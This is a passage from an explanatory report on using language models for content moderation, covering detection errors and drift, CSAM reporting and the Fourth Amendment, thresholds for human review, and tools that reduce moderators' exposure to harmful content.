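Counts of wrongful takedowns are harder to interpret. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of the rise could be due to more people hearing of the group and reporting takedowns to it, and the count does not show which takedowns came from a language model.

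In a well-known case from October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, then said its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. If the second explanation is right, the suspension was a serious automated error, but it had nothing to do with how a model judges content.

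### New words and deliberate evasion

A model can miss slurs that people invent after its training ends. Mike Pappas, who runs the moderation company Modulate, told The Star that people have to tell the system when a word such as "purple" becomes a racial slur. A Nigerian moderator said he reported slurs that his company's system had missed, and that it later began to detect some of them, including a derogatory Hausa term.

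With a language model, a platform can add the new meaning to its written policy and apply it the same day. But somebody still has to notice the word first, which is harder if the company has dismissed the moderators who speak the language. The new rule can also cause false positives, since most people who write "purple" will still mean the colour.

Some users learn which posts a platform removes, then alter the wording until similar posts stay up. Language models can now do that rewriting automatically and in bulk. Becker and colleagues repeated an earlier study of automated rewriting and confirmed its main finding, that the rewritten posts can get past hate speech detectors, although the original figures were slightly too high. The rewriting was slightly less effective against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against its older one.

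Developers have made more progress in stopping their own models from writing hate speech. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts in the original study but none when Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment. Two newer OpenAI models also produced none. But several small open-weight models, which anyone can download, still wrote hundreds each. Detection therefore still needs to improve, even with better safeguards on commercial models.

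### Decisions that change over time

A platform may test a model in June and get different decisions from it in September. Dai and colleagues reran their Wikipedia requests about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse 20 per cent of the pages in the abortion category, all of which it had previously repeated. OpenAI had not announced either change.

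The numbers behind these percentages are small. GPT-5's whole increase on abortion comes from two pages. Each topic has about ten pages, so the rise on Israel is from roughly two pages to six. Refusals also vary by chance. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had never refused the page in the regular rounds. They also sent two other pages 100 times each, and it refused "History of abortion" every time but never refused "Skilled worker", which is unrelated to abortion. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but they can only guess why.

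The study measured refusals rather than rulings on users' posts. In about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the text. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the only tested system designed to classify content, stayed constant between announced updates. The findings are therefore a warning mainly to platforms that use a general chat model as a moderator.

Newer models do not solve this problem, because replacing a model is also a change. GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent of the requests and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent, so a platform that switched from one to the other might get different decisions on some topics under the same policy. It can protect itself by using an open-weight model, which changes only when the platform changes it, or by regularly running a fixed set of test posts through the system and comparing the results.

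### The same mistake a million times

Human moderators often disagree about the same post, and a tired moderator may judge the same video differently at the end of a shift. A model with a fixed policy is more consistent, but it also makes the same errors more consistently, which can make them worse for the people they affect.

Suppose 1,000 people post messages that use a reclaimed slur, which the platform allows. If many different moderators review the messages and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any given message, they will remove about 100. If those 100 people each appeal to a different, equally reliable moderator, about ten messages will stay down. A model that misreads this use of the slur could remove all 1,000, and if the same model handles the appeals, nearly all the messages could stay down.

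The model could still have the lower overall error rate. If the 1,000 messages are part of a million posts, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to that rate, and a small improvement on ordinary posts would outweigh it. A small group can therefore lose nearly all its posts on a subject while the company truthfully reports fewer mistakes.

Human moderators' errors are not fully independent either. Moderators at one contractor learn the same guidelines from the same trainers, and with only two reviewers for Sinhala, one person's misunderstanding could affect half the decisions in the language. A model's repeated errors are also easier to correct once somebody has found them, because the platform can edit the rule, run the model again on every post it removed for that reason, and restore the ones removed by mistake. Correcting the scattered mistakes of thousands of moderators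 would mean reviewing everything again.

Platforms that use the same model can also share its errors. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching says that Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose which models they use, but are "highly likely" to be using or considering models like the ones in the study. If several platforms relied on the same model, someone whose posts it misread would have trouble finding anywhere to publish them. Prompting the model with a different policy on each platform would prevent some of these shared errors, but not those caused by a dialect the model can't interpret.

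Because models from different companies often disagree, a platform can use one to check another. Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce the differences between groups. Copies of one model would tend to repeat the same mistake, but unrelated models will sometimes disagree, and the platform can send those posts to a person. Moderators would then have to look at more posts, many of them ambiguous and sometimes graphic.

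## Child sexual abuse material

Platforms can set their own rules on insults or gore, but not on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, possessing it is a federal crime separate from distributing it, as the Eleventh Circuit confirmed in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). An outside team therefore can't collect CSAM and test models on it the way Majumdar and colleagues did with Bluesky posts. Measurements on real images have to come from companies, hotlines and police forces, which handle the material as part of their work.

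Mistakes also do more harm here. Missing a photograph can leave a child with an abuser, and wrongly flagging one can send the police to an innocent family's home.

### Copies and new images

Most of the files companies report are copies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images that year, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. The other 34.5 million files, or 62 per cent, were copies. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

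Hash matching suits this material well. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. If each hash stands for a different file, building the list took at least 36 million reviews. But each match can spare someone at a company from viewing the file again.

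Hash matching cannot identify new material, which is also the most likely to show a child who is in danger now. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a Google employee reviews a suspicious file if its hash matches nothing in the company's database. A classifier or language model could do this review instead, but it would have to estimate age as well as recognise a sexual act. Age can determine whether a picture is legal pornography or a crime, and there may be little in the picture to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

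Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97 per cent of them before any user complained, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. The remainder could be nearly a million items. Because so many copies are in circulation, the high percentage is little evidence that software recognises new abuse.

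### AI-generated images

Image generators can produce any number of new files that match no existing hash. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The companies that reported files had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023.

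Investigators need to know whether an image shows a real child or was generated by AI. Otherwise, they could spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as a fake. Many cases involve both, because offenders also use AI to alter pictures of real children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made material.

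The number of reports linked to AI is a poor guide to how fast the problem is growing. NCMEC first reported 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 22-fold rise. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found possible CSAM in AI training data and supplied nothing that police could act on. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page gives "more than 400,000" for 2025, which makes the rise about sixfold. Pfefferkorn also points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the "Generative AI" box for different reasons.

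Platforms have also misjudged or missed such material. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, describes AI videos on Facebook of coaches touching young athletes. Meta first said the videos broke no rule, then reversed its decision when the reporter followed up. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) covers a count by the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit. The ads reached more than 29,000 people, and many promoted "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Meta had removed about half of the ads by 1 September and took down the rest after receiving the group's findings.

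Platforms review advertisements before running them, so these 300 had already passed a check, though they are few compared with the 344,000 advertisements for nudify apps that Meta removed between November 2025 and January 2026. In October 2026 Meta announced a language model trained to spot "seemingly benign ad content" that covertly leads people to illegal material (MediaPost, *Meta*, 2026).

### Grooming conversations

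Grooming means winning a child's trust to exploit the child sexually. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, 158 per cent more than in 2024. The rise is partly due to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that requires companies to report enticement as well as CSAM.

Researchers can test models on grooming more easily than on images, because the federal possession offence covers visual material, not chat logs. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025) reviews studies whose methods range from older classifiers to language models, and *CAREBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language models on child-safety risks.

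One problem is timing. An adult might praise a child's skill at a game, ask whether anyone else is at home, suggest moving to a private app and then ask for a photograph. Most detectors label a whole conversation as grooming or not, so they are tested on chats that already include the request. Detection at that stage helps the police but comes late for the child. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) makes this criticism, and its companion paper, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), tests models on degrees of risk instead.

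The training data is another problem. Most detectors were trained on chats from sting operations, in which an adult posed as a child. Real victims, police officers and volunteer decoys write differently from one another. *A Fuzzy Evaluation* found that the amount of coded language varied between these groups and that the models' performance varied with it. A good score on sting chats is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on conversations with real children.

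If grooming is rare among private chats, even an accurate model will mostly flag harmless ones, such as conversations between children and their relatives or coaches.

### From an upload to a detective

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) describes one case from start to finish. In 2020 Stephen Johnson uploaded more than 200 abuse videos to his Google Drive account. That October, Google's matching software flagged some of his files and sent 19 reports to NCMEC without anyone at Google looking at them. NCMEC's computers added the results of an automated search, again with nobody looking, and forwarded everything to a police task force in Virginia. The task force passed the case to the police in Washington.

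In December, Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the videos, and he was apparently the first person in the chain to watch any of them. He confirmed that they showed abuse and began applying to search the account. The police arrested Johnson in October 2021, a year after the software flagged the files, and a court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison.

No US law required Google to scan Johnson's files, but a company that knows of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC. Some companies have a person confirm each file first. That was Yahoo's policy, and people there viewed all 241 suspect images and videos in the Brillhart case. Google had people view three of the four files it found in Brillhart's accounts and relied on a hash match for the fourth.

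Companies automate this step because of the volume of reports. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. Spending 30 seconds on one file from each of the 2 million would take nearly 17,000 hours a quarter. Meta could easily afford the roughly 35 full-time employees needed, but they would spend all day viewing the sexual abuse of children.

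### When a person's viewing matters in court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search. It doesn't apply to private companies, and the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they learn nothing significant beyond what that search revealed. In the leading case, from 1984, FedEx staff had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, so a federal agent could examine the parcel without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as a private search if nobody has opened the suspect's own file.

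In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments with known CSAM. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them, but a San Diego police officer did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment, and the prosecution lost the evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sent Child Porn to Police, but They Still Needed Warrant* (2021).

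The regional federal appeals courts have since divided. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2024, as did the Fourth in March 2026, in *United States v. Lowers*. These courts compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope. They reason that the police learn little from a match about what the picture shows, and that an employee who once looked at someone else's copy has not searched the suspect's. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already ruled the other way, and the Eleventh joined them in July 2026, in Brillhart's case. It reasoned that two files with the same hash are the same file, so an officer learns nothing new by opening the second copy, and that the chance of a false match is below one in a billion.

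The Eleventh Circuit has the stronger technical argument where the match is exact. But Google's software also flags altered videos and videos that contain only part of a known one, and in Lowers' case the court had no evidence of how often the software was wrong. For that reason the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether Sullivan had needed a warrant. It knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match, though the Wisconsin Supreme Court may have done so six months earlier. In *State v. Gasper*, Snapchat had flagged a 16-second video with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A detective testified that the program compares pieces of a file for similarity. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had watched the video, and the court held that the police needed no warrant. In April 2026, Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (*Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026, docket).

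In practice, most of these defendants lost even where the police should have had a warrant. The Second Circuit upheld a conviction because the officers had believed in good faith that they didn't need a warrant. In Lowers' case, the police found the decisive evidence months later by other means. Sullivan had gone back to a magistrate judge, who told him that no warrant was necessary. But the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a federal case in which the judge rejected the good-faith argument. That ruling came four months before the one in Gasper's case, and federal and state courts in Wisconsin have now treated unviewed files in opposite ways.

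All these decisions concern hash matches, in which a person had viewed the original file or one very like it. When a classifier or language model flags a new image, perhaps no one has ever viewed it. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search has to involve a human being. The police training company Lexipol reads Gasper as not requiring a person to view the file, but even that ruling depended on "virtual certainty" about what the video contained, which a model that is right nine times out of ten doesn't provide. Police in any jurisdiction would be wise to get a warrant when a report is based only on a model's output.

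Companies can state on NCMEC's report form whether they viewed the entire file, and their answer can affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In a case about a file on Microsoft's OneDrive, the Ninth Circuit (2023) accepted a search without a warrant because Microsoft had answered "Yes" and its managers confirmed what that meant. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, neither NCMEC nor the police can safely open the file without a warrant if the company leaves the question blank, and some platforms skip the viewing because they don't want to expose their staff. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, during which evidence may disappear, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*.

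Automation at the company thus moves some of the viewing to a police officer and may delay the rescue of a child. As a compromise, employees could view one or two files per report and clearly mark them, which might be enough to start most investigations. In Lowers' case, a Google employee opened 31 of the 156 matched files. The detective then opened at least three of the other 125, which was the illegal search. If she had chosen from the 31, she probably would not have needed a warrant. Meta says people will keep a key role in its reports to law enforcement, but that could mean anything from viewing each file to checking a sample.

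### Reports that lead nowhere

More than 10 per cent of the reports that companies submitted in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. For 12 companies, including Zoom, Grindr and xAI, more than half of their reports had this problem. NCMEC says xAI, Grindr and Amazon AI Services improved markedly in early 2026.

NCMEC sorts reports into "referrals", which give the police enough information to work with, and "informational" reports, which lack detail or concern an image that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to about 2 million more than the year's total of 21.3 million reports, so neither figure is an exact share of the total.

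A referral can still waste an officer's time. Lawfare describes a well-known meme of a naked child that people share as a joke. It meets the legal definition of CSAM, so companies keep reporting it, and an officer may spend 15 minutes closing three such reports. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", and Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed the federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The officials worked for a state that was suing Meta and later won a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Sinha's explanation is still plausible, because a company that fails to report known CSAM breaks the law, while reporting too much mostly takes up police time. After the Lowers ruling, the law firm ZwillGen advised companies to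 report broadly, even when a victim's exact age isn't obvious.

Better software would not prevent every delay. The report on Lowers reached a sheriff's office in October 2019 and sat there for nearly six months before the internet address turned out to belong to a home in a different part of Virginia. Police there searched the house of a couple with two young children, seized ten devices and found nothing on them. The suspect was an older son who had moved away.

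### People wrongly accused

Hash matching rarely produces a false match between different files, but it repeats any mistake in the database. If a reviewer labelled an innocent picture as CSAM, every copy of that picture will match. In Lowers' case, the court had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were.

A model that judges new images can mistake a medical photo for abuse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures, closed his account and reported him. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

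Even a very good classifier would produce many such cases. Suppose people upload a billion private photographs, of which 1,000 show new abuse. A classifier that catches 900 of these and wrongly flags only one harmless picture in 100,000 will also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so 92 per cent of its flags will be wrong. If the company bans and reports people automatically, thousands of innocent people will be accused of one of the most despised crimes. If employees check first, they will have to look through about 10,900 pictures, mostly of children in the bath or on the beach. The check protects innocent people far better, but it also invades their privacy. A company can also keep a ban in place after the police have cleared someone, as happened in the San Francisco case.

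The companies could tell from their appeals how many bans of this kind are mistaken. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, has agreed for the first time to examine how the company disables accounts.

### What analysts and police examiners still view

Hotline analysts and police examiners run the same risk of secondary trauma as moderators, and their queues contain far more abuse. Software can spare them much of the viewing. Once an analyst at NCMEC has labelled a file with details such as the child's estimated age range and any violence, the system recognises later copies and labels them automatically, so staff view far fewer files than NCMEC receives. Staff still labelled 14.6 million of the newer files in 2025, or about 40,000 a day. That was about a quarter of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies submitted.

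AI grading could reduce that number further by sorting images that match no hash. Suppose the police seize a laptop with 200,000 pictures. Hash matching identifies 30,000 as known abuse. A model scores the other 170,000 and flags 2,000 as likely abuse. The examiner views those 2,000 and a random 1,000 of the rest, which is less than 2 per cent of the unmatched pictures.

How much review the model can take over depends on what it misses. If the laptop held 500 new abuse images and the model caught 450, the other 50 would be among 168,000 unflagged pictures. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in four chance of including any of them. The missed images would hardly matter for a conviction, because 450 are plenty. But one of them could be the only picture of a child whom nobody has identified yet. An examiner who only needs evidence for a charge can therefore rely on the model's grading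 much more than one who is looking for victims.

Identifying a child also takes more than grading files, because someone has to notice a clue such as a school badge, an accent or the view from a window, and connect it with other files from the same room. Models can help, for example by cropping out the background so that an examiner can study it without seeing the abuse. They can't yet take over responsibility for deciding that a particular child is in danger and sending the police. In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger, which it found partly by having staff read chats and view files.

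Jurors sometimes see this material in court. At Brillhart's trial, the prosecution showed the jury a small selection of images and videos over the defence's objection. The judge had allowed this without personally reviewing the files, and the appeals court let that decision stand.

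## Which cases people still review

A platform that moderates with a language model has to choose which of the model's decisions to carry out without human review. This choice determines how much disturbing material reviewers still see and how many of the model's mistakes nobody catches.

### Two thresholds

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a model estimates how likely a post is to break a rule and the platform compares that estimate with two fixed thresholds. The platform automatically removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to moderators.

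Where the thresholds should be depends on three costs. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives missing a toxic comment a cost of 5, removing a harmless one a cost of 1, and asking a person to decide a cost of 0.5. Only the ratios matter. If a comment has a probability p of being toxic, the expected costs are:

- leave it up: 5 × p
- remove it: 1 × (1 − p)
- send it to a person: 0.5

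Leaving the comment up has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.5 / 5, or 10 per cent. Removing it has the lowest when p is above 1 − 0.5 / 1, or 50 per cent. Between 10 and 50 per cent, human review has the lowest. The table gives the thresholds for Yadav's costs and for three invented sets.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong removal | Cost of a human view | Leave up below | Remove above |
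|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 15% | 25% |

Wrongly removing evidence of a crime might do 10 times as much harm as having a person review the post, and the platform should then be 90 per cent sure before it removes the post without review. Missing a suicide threat might do 1,000 times as much harm as a review. People should then check any post with more than a one in a thousand chance of being a genuine threat, although most of these posts may be false alarms.

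The cost of a human view can include the risk of trauma as well as wages. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, people review only posts with a 15–25 per cent chance of being harmful, so moderators see much less. But the platform then removes some posts that have nearly a 75 per cent chance of being harmless. At a cost of about 0.83, the two thresholds meet and people review nothing. Unless the model also becomes more accurate, protecting moderators this way shifts some of the harm to users.

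Companies may leave trauma out when they calculate the cost of human review. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at Zefr, calculated the cost of a human review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate, and the cost of an error as the revenue lost when dissatisfied customers leave. A review cost about 64 per cent as much as an error. Neither cost includes harm to the reviewer or to the person whose post the platform misjudged.

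Staffing also affects the thresholds. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* points out that fixed thresholds ignore changes in how many posts arrive and how many people are available to review them. If moderators can handle 10,000 posts a day and the middle band contains 18,000, the backlog grows by 8,000 a day, and harmful posts may stay up while they wait. The platform can hire more people or narrow the band. A company that has already cut its staff may have to narrow it, however harmful the resulting mistakes are.

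### Confident mistakes

Thresholds send the right posts to human reviewers only if the model's estimates are accurate. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that had each been rated toxic or not by several people. When the model gave a comment a 97 per cent probability of being toxic, only 49 per cent of the raters, on average, had called it toxic. The model gave a score of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 41 per cent of raters did not consider toxic.

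The model's confidence barely correlated with how much people disagreed (−0.04). A platform that relied on it would automatically remove many sarcastic or coded comments that divide human readers. Yadav predicted disagreement better by also asking the model about six specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measuring how many of the answers were borderline. When comparing a highly contested comment with a less contested one, this method ranked the highly contested comment higher about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the model's confidence. However, it did little better than chance on hate speech from another platform.

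It is unclear whether contested posts should go to people. Under Yadav's costs, removing a comment that splits the raters evenly costs 0.5, and so does asking a moderator, so the review saves nothing. The moderator's view may also be just one more opinion. The case for human review is stronger if the platform wants a person to take responsibility for disputed judgements, but it would then need a different signal for choosing which posts to review than if it only wanted to avoid high-cost mistakes.

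Bachar and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict when the first one was wrong. It used the first model's word probabilities, its stated confidence, and two extra answers that the prompt allowed: that the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because a transcript was missing, or that the policy did not clearly cover the case. A senior reviewer can look for missing evidence. If the policy has a gap, someone has to rewrite the rule, and the model may then be able to judge similar posts without anyone viewing them.

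The method escalated 16 to 26 per cent of text decisions and 5 to 27 per cent of video decisions to people, depending on which language model made the first decision. With GPT-4o mini on text, it escalated 148 of about 900 decisions and, judging by the published scores, caught about 105 of the model's 150 errors. A simple confidence threshold caught about 119 but needed 339 escalations. Using the second model would therefore more than halve the number of text decisions moderators review, but would miss about 14 more errors.

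Human review saved much less money than Bachar and colleagues report. They say costs fell from $127 with no human review to $38, but their formula adds a charge for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each caught one, which counts the benefit twice. If the benefit is counted once, the saving is roughly 7 per cent, because the 148 reviews cost as much as about 95 errors and prevented about 105.

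### How much people still see

The earlier example, based on the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, had a million posts, 27,000 of them harmful. Gemini 3.5 flagged about 32,890 posts, of which 18,090 were harmful. How much moderators see depends on what the platform does with the flagged posts. For the third row of the table, suppose the model is very confident that 15,000 of the flagged posts are harmful and is right about 14,000 of those, and the platform removes all 15,000 automatically.

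| Arrangement | Posts people view | Harmful posts they view | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 1,000,000 | 27,000 | 2.7% |
| People check every flag | 32,890 | 18,090 | 55% |
| Model removes 15,000 alone, people check the other flags | 17,890 | 4,090 | 23% |
| Model acts alone on every flag | 0 | 0 | – |

If people check every post the model flags, they view 97 per cent fewer posts but only a third fewer harmful ones. That third is the 8,910 harmful posts the model missed, which other users may see instead.

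Moderators also see harmful posts much more often. A moderator who reviews 1,000 posts a day sees 27 harmful ones if the posts are unfiltered and 550 if they have been flagged. Reviewing only the flagged posts takes about 33 working days instead of 1,000. If the company cuts its staff to match, far fewer people see harmful posts, but each of them sees about 20 times as many a day.

People see substantially fewer harmful posts only when the model acts without human review. In the third arrangement, they view 77 per cent fewer harmful posts than if they checked every flag. But the platform also removes 1,000 harmless posts without a human check, compared with about 14,800 if the model acted alone on every flag.

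No large platform asks people to review a million unfiltered posts, so the first row exaggerates what moderators used to see. Classifiers and user reports had already filtered moderators' queues. The effect of adding a model depends on what it removes from those queues. If a model cleared 80 per cent of the TikTok queue in London as harmless, without clearing any graphic videos, graphic videos would rise from about 3 to 15 per cent of what remained. A moderator with a target of 1,000 videos a day would then see 150 graphic ones instead of 30.

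Most violations, such as the crude insults on Bluesky, are not traumatic, so the reduction in traumatic viewing could be larger or smaller than 77 per cent. It would be larger if models had the highest confidence on the worst material. It could be smaller because a model can identify a killing in a video with high confidence but have low confidence about whether the person who posted it was documenting the crime or celebrating it, and a moderator would then have to watch the video.

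### The work that remains

People still have to review appeals as well as the uncertain posts. The model's confident mistakes never enter the middle band, so an appeal may be the only way for a person to find them. Suppose appeals come from everyone whose post the model wrongly removed and from 5 per cent of those whose posts it rightly removed. People would then view another 1,700 posts, 700 of them harmful.

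Threats to someone's life also need human review, because somebody has to decide within minutes whether to call the emergency services, often knowing little about who or where the user is. Software can move these posts to the front of the queue, but because the threshold for checking them is low, moderators may go through many jokes and song lyrics to find one real threat. Reports to the police often need human review too, partly because American courts may treat a file differently if someone at the company has viewed it.

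New rules also require human review, because the platform cannot test whether a model applies a rule correctly until experts have labelled some examples. The same is true of unfamiliar kinds of content, such as footage from a new armed group.

Finally, people have to check samples of the model's decisions. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates moderation queues, describes measuring classifiers' accuracy by sending some of the content they flag to human reviewers. This finds wrong flags but not missed violations. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* notes that people review only the posts the algorithm selects for them. If the model gives posts containing a new slur a low score, no reviewer sees them, and the platform gets no labels to correct the model with.

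To estimate how many harmful posts the model missed, people can review a random sample of the posts it did not flag. In the million-post example, 0.92 per cent of the 967,110 unflagged posts are harmful, so a random 10,000 would contain about 92 harmful posts. That is enough to estimate that the model missed between about 7,100 and 10,700. The platform also has to sample the automatic removals. Measuring a precision of 93 per cent to within 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 625 removed posts, of which about 580 would be harmful.

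Including the appeals and both samples, people in the third arrangement would view about 5,460 harmful posts, still 70 per cent fewer than if they checked every flag. On a large platform, the samples would be a small share of billions of posts. But people can learn little about any one rule or language from an overall sample. Sampling 625 removals for each of ten rules in each of 30 languages would require 187,500 views, mostly of harmful posts.

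Meta's March 2026 announcement gives a similar but shorter list of what people will keep doing. They will evaluate the AI systems and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as reports to law enforcement and appeals against disabled accounts. Meta does not promise that people will review appeals against the removal of a single post, which would reveal many of the mistakes the AI systems make with high confidence. The announcement does not mention threats to life, although "highest risk" decisions could include them.

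Meta plans to hand repetitive reviews of graphic content to AI, which could spare moderators a great deal of exposure if people don't have to confirm each decision. It also assigns AI to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Software can respond faster than people once someone has recognised a new tactic, but Meta would still need people to check random samples for tactics its models miss. Meta's announcement gives no figure for how much graphic material people will still view.

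### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Platforms can make posts less vivid for the people who still have to view them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how some moderators already do this themselves by shrinking images and muting the sound, because media affects them much more strongly with sound. In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators settings to blur images and video and to mute audio.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested two such changes on working moderators at Google (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). The moderators reviewed normal images for two weeks, then either greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Greyscale increased their positive feelings, while blurring irritated them and reduced those feelings. Neither changed their negative feelings. Since everyone saw the normal images first, some of the change may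 have come from expecting the new format to help or from something else that happened in those weeks.

Blur works better when moderators can control it. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked online workers to sort images as sexual, violent or safe using six interfaces. A strong blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, and a medium one by about 12. When workers could temporarily clear a small area by moving the mouse over it, they were about as fast and accurate as with unblurred images, and reported significantly less exhaustion. In that group, 18 per cent agreed that the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw unblurred images.

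Those workers judged only nine images each, so they were guessing how a full-time job would feel. Their overall balance of positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the interfaces. In two later experiments, with 309 and 365 people acting as moderators, neither fixed blur nor greyscale reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories of the images. People who saw the blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. Given a choice of format, 70 per cent of participants chose the unmodified images, and about half of that group said they wanted to judge accurately.

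Language models make a similar approach possible for text. HateBuffer, a tool from the South Korean university KAIST, hides which group a comment attacks and uses a language model to paraphrase the abuse. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on 80 people in four groups. Each person judged 100 comments, half of them hateful.

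| Version | Accuracy | Share of hateful comments removed | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18.1 |
| Abuse paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on click | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25.2 |

The differences in accuracy and in the share removed were not statistically significant, but those in time were. People who saw modified comments rated them as less hateful, but their mood dropped and their fatigue rose about as much as in the group that read the original text. In interviews, many described the tool as a buffer, and 75 per cent of those asked agreed that the paraphrasing protected their wellbeing. With 20 people in each group and less than half an hour of work, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Alternatively, people may have liked the tool even though it did not help them.

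The extra time matters more in a workplace with quotas. The full version took 39 per cent longer, so a moderator with a target of 172 items an hour would have to fall behind or stop using it. A company that wants its staff to use such tools has to lower the target.

Jafari and Allan, in *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, replaced the people attacked in posts with fictional characters. In their harmless example, a complaint about bakers becomes one about hobbits. Student volunteers from groups often targeted by hate speech reported less distress when judging the altered posts, but were also less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because whether an insult breaks a rule can depend on whom it insults.

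For images and video, a language model could write a plain description and let the moderator decide whether to look. "A man lies in the street, bleeding from the head, while two others kick him" might be enough for the moderator to apply a rule against graphic violence. There seems to be no public test of this on graphic video. The moderator would depend on the model to mention details that matter, such as a reporter's microphone at the edge of the frame.

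Savio and colleagues argue that moderators need help coping as well as changes to the content they review. They cite an experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress, perhaps because the pictures could not relieve fatigue that had built up over years.

### When reviewers follow the model

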